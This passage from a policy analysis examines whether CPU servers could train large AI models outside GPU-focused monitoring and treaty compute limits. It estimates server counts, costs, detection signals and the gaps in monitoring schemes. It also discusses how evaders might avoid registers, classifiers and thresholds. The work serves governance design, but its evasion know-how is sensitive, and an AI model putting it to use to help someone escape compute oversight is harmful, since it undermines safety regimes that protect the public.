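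These records can also help identify the type of work. Classifiers trained on usage data from a computing centre at MIT recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten network designs. The signals included power use, network traffic, memory traffic and how busy the accelerator's cores were. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

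Existing classifiers would also have difficulty identifying a CPU training job, even an undisguised one. A server without an accelerator gives no reading for accelerator cores, so the provider would need to collect examples of CPU training and build a new classifier. Few examples exist because hardly anyone trains large models on CPUs.

Rare events are also hard to pick out with a test that is only 95% accurate. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large CPU customers, one of whom is training a model, and the classifier has a 5% chance of misclassifying each customer. It would probably flag the right customer, along with about 50 others, and someone would then have to contact all of them.

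### How a CPU run of 10^25 FLOP would look

At the speeds assumed earlier, a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs 28,000 of Amazon's CPU servers if they lose no speed by working together. The loss would be large in practice, so these figures are the least a provider would see:

| | CPU servers | H100 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of servers | 28,000 | 460 |
| Rent at list price | $590 million | $55 million |
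| Power, including cooling | about 36 MW | about 6 MW |

Any cloud company would notice an order this large. Amazon's cloud division had revenue of about $33 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so the order would add nearly 2% to a quarter's sales. The servers have 5.4 million virtual CPUs in total. Amazon limits how many virtual CPUs an account can run in each region, and customers must request more. For this many, staff would have to find the servers, probably months ahead, and place them close together on the network.

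The size of the order would not show what it was for. In 2017, researchers at Clemson University ran 1.1 million of Amazon's virtual CPUs at once to study the topics in large collections of text. Film studios, banks and drug companies also rent large numbers of CPU servers. Such jobs usually last hours or days, while a training run keeps every server busy for months.

Network traffic would be a better clue. In data-parallel training at this scale, the servers would spend much of their time exchanging gradients, all at the same moments. Servers that render film frames or screen drug molecules mostly work alone, and web servers mainly exchange data with visitors and databases. Weather and fluid simulations look more like training because their servers also exchange results at every step.

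Even a 36-megawatt power draw would reveal little to an observer outside the building. Ansari points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study measures how often a power-based test would raise a false alarm. Cloud data centres also keep large numbers of CPU servers running all the time, so if the customer rented servers that were already on, the site's consumption would rise by less than 36 megawatts.

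Working out whether the run had passed a legal limit would be harder still. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) examines how regulators could verify training compute. One check is whether the hardware-based and parameter-based estimates agree. GPU utilisation is usually between 20% and 50%, so the hardware gives a fair estimate, but CPU utilisation varies much more. The 28,000 servers could theoretically do 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. At 20% utilisation they would do about 10^25, and at 2%, which is possible with slow networking, only about 10^24. A provider could tell a regulator that the run might have crossed the EU's limit, but only the developer's own records would show whether it had.

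If a monitoring scheme missed a run this large, the cause would therefore be the scheme's design. If it requires providers to report only customers with many GPUs, the regulator would not learn of a $590 million CPU contract, even though the provider's managers would know about it. A smaller run, such as one of 10^23 FLOP on 280 servers, would be easier to miss because it would look like many other corporate accounts.

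### Extending the rules to CPUs

The most direct remedy is to count operations per second on any chip. If the November 2026 rule did this and kept its limit of 12 million TPP, about 3,300 of Amazon's CPU servers would reach the limit. Without AMX, it would take about 27,000 of the same servers, because TPP measures a chip's capacity for matrix arithmetic. Large Chinese retailers and game companies may well use several thousand servers abroad, and would then need a licence or an exemption for work unrelated to AI.

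A regulator could reduce the burden by counting only CPUs with matrix extensions. This would leave out nearly all servers from before 2023 and AMD's chips up to 2025, on which training costs about 100 times as much as on GPUs. This distinction is useful for now, but it will become less so as companies replace old servers and Intel and AMD adopt ACE. In a few years, most new server CPUs may have a matrix unit, whether or not the buyer wants one.

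Monitoring how customers use the matrix units would stay useful for longer. Intel's processors can count the cycles in which the AMX unit is busy. A cloud company could collect that count without reading the customer's data, though customers who rent a whole physical machine have more control over the machine and might not share the count. The company could also hide the AMX instructions from a virtual server until the customer asked for them, much as it makes customers ask for GPUs. This would annoy people who run finished AI models on CPUs, and the company would have to process their requests.

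A simpler method needs only billing records. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a legal limit. Amazon's CPU server, running at its theoretical peak, would take 12.3 million server-hours to reach the EU's limit of 10^25 FLOP, so a customer who used fewer could not have reached it on those servers, however good the software. A warning at a tenth of that total, about 1.2 million server-hours, would give the provider time to ask questions.

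The network condition for clusters is meant to exclude groups of computers that could not train a large model together. But a threshold of 100 Gb/s per server would also exempt the CPU servers that Amazon rents most widely, which could still manage a training run of around 10^24 FLOP at 50 Gb/s. A lower threshold would cover these servers, but also many that do other work.

### False alarms and privacy

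Scientific computing would cause many of the false alarms, since simulations use thousands of CPUs for long periods and exchange a lot of data. A provider could distinguish most simulations from training by the type of arithmetic they use. Simulations traditionally use 64-bit numbers, which Intel's AMX units cannot multiply, so a weather model would leave those units almost idle. This test would not work on LineShine, whose matrix units also handle 64-bit numbers. Running a trained language model also keeps AMX busy, but most such jobs fit on one server, so they need little traffic between servers. A provider that looked for heavy AMX use together with heavy traffic between servers could probably rule out the large majority of its customers, although nobody has published a test of this on CPUs.

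Privacy is a stronger objection to monitoring CPUs than GPUs because many more people rent CPUs. An identification rule for the largest GPU clusters would affect AI companies and a limited number of other customers. The same rule for all CPU servers would make cloud companies collect and store personal details from small shops, charities and journalists, which hackers might then steal. Foreign customers who disliked this could move to providers outside the United States, where American officials would see even less. The Senate's version of the *Remote Access Security Act* would require the Commerce Department to report within a year on how to protect privacy and keep compliance costs low.

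Most of these costs come from applying a rule to small customers. If providers checked identities only above 1.2 million server-hours in 90 days, the checks would apply only to customers spending about $12 million or more in that time. Customers that large usually negotiate a contract, so the provider already knows who they are, and asking about the purpose of the work would add little cost. However, the rule would miss smaller runs. At 20% utilisation, a customer could do 2 × 10^23 FLOP before the first warning, which exceeds the EU's guideline threshold for general-purpose models and the revoked American threshold for biological models.

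## Strict limits on training and the existing stock of CPUs

About 2,800 rented CPU servers could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, but few developers have a reason to try while they can use GPUs. More would have a reason if governments agreed to register or remove AI accelerators and to ban training above a low limit. No such agreement exists, but several groups have drafted one.

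### The limits in the draft agreements

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these limits:

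| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | no approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | approval in advance, monitoring, and approved methods only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | banned |

The ban starts below the compute used to train some 2025 models. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and that a training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need.

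The draft counts operations either as they are or as 16-bit equivalents, whichever gives the higher total. A 32-bit operation therefore counts as two, while an 8-bit operation still counts as one. A developer training in 32-bit numbers on old CPUs would reach the ban's threshold after 5 × 10^23 operations.

Another draft, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would ban AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" and regulate those above a lower one. It defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, which, read literally, excludes the 16-bit arithmetic that GPUs and newer CPUs use for most training. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that would oversee the limit and could lower it as algorithms improve. That plan relies on hardware that reports its own use to the agency, which existing CPUs cannot do.

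### Whether CPUs count as a covered cluster

A limit on operations is hard to enforce without knowing where the computing power is. Scher and colleagues would therefore require owners to keep every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility open to inspection. The term means any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with more computing power or accelerator memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as networked if they are in the same place, their servers exchange data at more than 25 Gb/s, or they work together on a job.

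CPUs can meet this definition. Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they rely on total capacity. Their examples of covered clusters include "every supercomputer". About 70 of Amazon's CPU servers match the peak speed of 16 H100s. With the servers' matrix units switched off, about 560 would be needed, because the draft also weights speed by bit length.

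A group of CPUs just under the limit would be less useful to an evader than 16 H100s. At 20% utilisation, 70 of the servers would take 37 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and ten years to perform 10^24. Scher and colleagues estimate, on optimistic assumptions, that the H100s would take 7.3 days and two years respectively.

However, the definition also covers many servers that are not used to train AI. A bank with a hundred new servers in one hall could own a covered cluster without ever having trained a model. The draft allows lighter checks where AI work is unlikely, but someone would still have to find and assess all these halls.

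The enforcement articles also fit CPUs less well than the definition does. Owners must register the AI chips in their clusters, and inspectors must follow new AI chips from the factory to a declared site. Other advanced chips can move freely between member countries and need authorisation only when they go to non-members. The draft's definition of an AI chip may include hardware that someone can "effectively" repurpose for AI, which could describe a Xeon with AMX. The negotiators would have to settle this in an annex.

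### The computing power of the world's servers

No public register lists the world's server CPUs, but shipments, service life and speed give a rough total. The inputs below are assumptions, chosen to give a wide range:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Servers shipped per year | 12 million | 15 million |
| Years in service | 4 | 6 |
| Servers in use | 48 million | 90 million |
| Share with matrix units | 10% | 30% |
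| Peak of a server with matrix units | 100 TFLOP/s | 200 TFLOP/s |
| Peak of a server without them | 3 TFLOP/s | 8 TFLOP/s |
| Total in H100-equivalents | 0.6 million | 6 million |

Servers with matrix units provide about 80 to 90% of the total, although they are a minority of the machines. The number of these servers is the largest uncertainty.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* allows a rough estimate of the stock of accelerators. Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, and the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If those TPUs made up 25% to 50% of that quarter's sales, the total sold was 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents. Assuming steady 2.5-fold annual growth, total sales to date are about 4.9 times that quarter's, or roughly 20 to 40 million H100-equivalents.

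The world's server CPUs therefore have between 2% and 30% of the combined peak speed of its AI accelerators. Lower utilisation would nearly halve this share in actual training. The share is also probably falling, since Epoch AI finds that new AI capacity doubles every nine months.

Most of this CPU capacity could never work on a single model. Perhaps a fifth to a half of it is in large data centres with fast enough networks, and even there a developer would want all the servers in one place. On the assumptions in the table, the matrix units at a site with 50,000 servers would equal 500 to 3,000 H100s. At 20% utilisation they could do 10^24 FLOP in 116 days in the low case and 19 days in the high case, though the 15,000 servers in the high case would lose a good deal of time to communication.

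The world's CPUs are a poor substitute for its accelerators, but very few of them are needed to exceed a training limit of 10^24 FLOP. A 90-day run would take 2,800 servers, which is less than 0.1% of the servers with matrix units, even using the low estimate of how many exist.

Hidden accelerators would be a bigger problem than CPUs at first. About 370 H100s could do the same run in the same time, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. They propose finding clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, those above 100 within 100 days, and the rest over two years. The better this search worked, the more attractive CPUs would become to anyone still trying to evade the limit.

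### How efficiency gains erode a fixed limit

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and fitted the equation

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. Three families of Llama models, each trained with a fixed recipe at several sizes, gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. Because k differed considerably among the three families, the estimate ranges from no improvement to a factor of 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an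 older estimate of 2 to 6.

At sixfold a year, a tenfold CPU penalty is worth about 15 months of progress. At threefold it is worth 25 months. The table applies the sixfold rate to a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP, with hardware prices held constant:

| | Compute needed | CPU servers for 90 days | Cost on CPUs | Cost on GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^24 FLOP | 2,800 | $59 million | $5.5 million |
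| After one year | 1.7 × 10^23 | 470 | $10 million | $0.9 million |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^22 | 78 | $1.6 million | $150,000 |

After two years, training the model on CPUs would cost less than a third of what it costs on GPUs today, and the 78 servers would barely qualify as a covered cluster.

One objection is that developers with accelerators benefit equally. The GPU run is still about eleven times cheaper in every row, and the largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so someone training on CPUs would never catch up with the leading laboratories.

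This reply is convincing for export controls, which are meant to keep a rival behind. It is less convincing for a permanent limit meant to keep everyone below a dangerous level of capability. If that level stays the same, efficiency gains let hidden GPUs reach it first and CPUs about 15 months later. CPUs would add to the problem, but a treaty that could not stop efficiency gains would already be failing before CPUs mattered.

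Figures from Anthropic suggest that this could happen fairly soon. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 after 2.6 years. A well-funded group could then train a model with that capability on 2,800 CPU servers while staying within MIRI's limit.

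The day after Kaplan's article appeared, backslashN wrote on the forum LessWrong that the disclosure was very bad news for treaties that depend on verifying compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Another user replied that the disclosure covers only "most" Claude models, so the strongest may have used more compute. An evader would also need to know Anthropic's methods. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The 2.6 years are therefore probably too short for an outsider, unless the methods leak or others rediscover them.

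Scher and colleagues accept that a limit on compute cannot last by itself, so their draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train. The ban covers methods for training outside monitored facilities and could extend to work on efficient training with consumer hardware. A successor to SLIDE that worked well on language models would probably be illegal. But such research needs few people and little equipment, and the draft relies mainly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to detect it.

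Without a research ban, regulators would have to monitor smaller and smaller amounts of computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and would need about 1,000 two years later. *is a pause enforceable new paper out*, a post introducing research on treaty enforcement, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, where the training runs it must police are too small for enforcement to work. Policies would reach that point sooner if there were a large stock of unregistered CPUs.

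### Registers and on-chip safeguards

A register of accelerators is feasible because there are few enough of them, made by few enough companies. Inspectors can also recognise them by their high-bandwidth memory and large matrix units. Scher and colleagues suggest starting production checks with that memory, but these checks would miss ordinary server CPUs.

The draft requires owners to update the register every 90 days and to give two weeks' notice before moving a chip. If those rules applied to all server CPUs, they would cover tens of millions of machines, plus 12 to 15 million new ones each year. Even an accurate register would not show which machines were training a model, and the draft allows only 20 surprise inspections per country each year.

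Safeguards inside the chip could in principle replace some of this paperwork. Ansari describes three designs for metering an accelerator:

- Thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each of which stops working when a licensed allowance of computation runs out. About 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.
- A separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, which checks every instruction and all data going to or from the AI chip.
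- The performance counters that the H100 already has, with added logic to enforce a maximum. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a determined owner, because firmware can reach the counters.

None of these would transfer easily to a CPU. An accelerator that stops at its limit halts an AI job, but a CPU that stops also halts the operating system and whatever else the server runs, such as a hospital's patient records system. A safer design would meter only the matrix unit, but the owner could then train using the CPU's vector instructions, at roughly ten times the cost.

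CPUs also stay in service too long for a quick change. Ansari cites estimates that on-chip metering for accelerators would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely. If CPU makers began today and needed the same development time, the first protected chips would appear between 2028 and 2030. Servers last four to six years, so unprotected ones would remain common until some time between 2032 and 2036.

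A cheaper measure for existing CPUs would be to disable their matrix units through a firmware update everywhere except in declared facilities. This would raise the cost penalty from a factor of about 11 to about 100, enough to offset about 15 more months of efficiency gains at the sixfold annual rate. Cloud companies would probably comply if the law required it, but a government or private owner planning to break the limit would not install the update.

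MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at only three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Scher and colleagues expect that home computers would eventually become dangerous too if efficiency kept improving. They doubt that anyone could monitor these machines and think it would be wrong to try. Server CPUs would become a problem earlier because they are already housed together in large data centers with fast networks.

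### Existing models and small specialised ones

An evader could start with an existing model. As of mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The draft agreement cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so it limits further training. A 90-day run at the 10^23 FLOP limit would need only about 280 CPU servers, and many companies already own that many. Reinforcement learning would be slower because the model has to generate large amounts of text.

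Specialised models can be smaller still. Meta's ESM-2 family of protein models, released in 2022, includes one with 650 million parameters, trained on about a trillion tokens of protein sequence. By the rule of thumb, training it took 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which 11 of Amazon's CPU servers could do in 90 days for about $230,000. A university department could afford that, and no cloud company would find the order unusual.

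This is the clearest case of useful training that already fits on CPUs, but CPUs make little difference to how well the draft agreement would control it. A run of that size is below the 10^22 FLOP limit, so a developer could legally do it on a few GPUs in days. The draft also permits research on specialised uses such as drug discovery, and lets the coalition approve exceptions above the normal limits. The largest version of ESM3, a later protein model, took about 10^24 FLOP and might need an exception.

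CPUs would matter more if governments set a much lower limit for models that could help someone design a pathogen. If the limit were 10^21 FLOP, one CPU server could reach it in under nine months, and ten could reach it in less than four weeks. A register of accelerators would not detect this training, so governments would have to rely on other controls, such as restricting access to the most dangerous biological data and screening orders for synthetic DNA.
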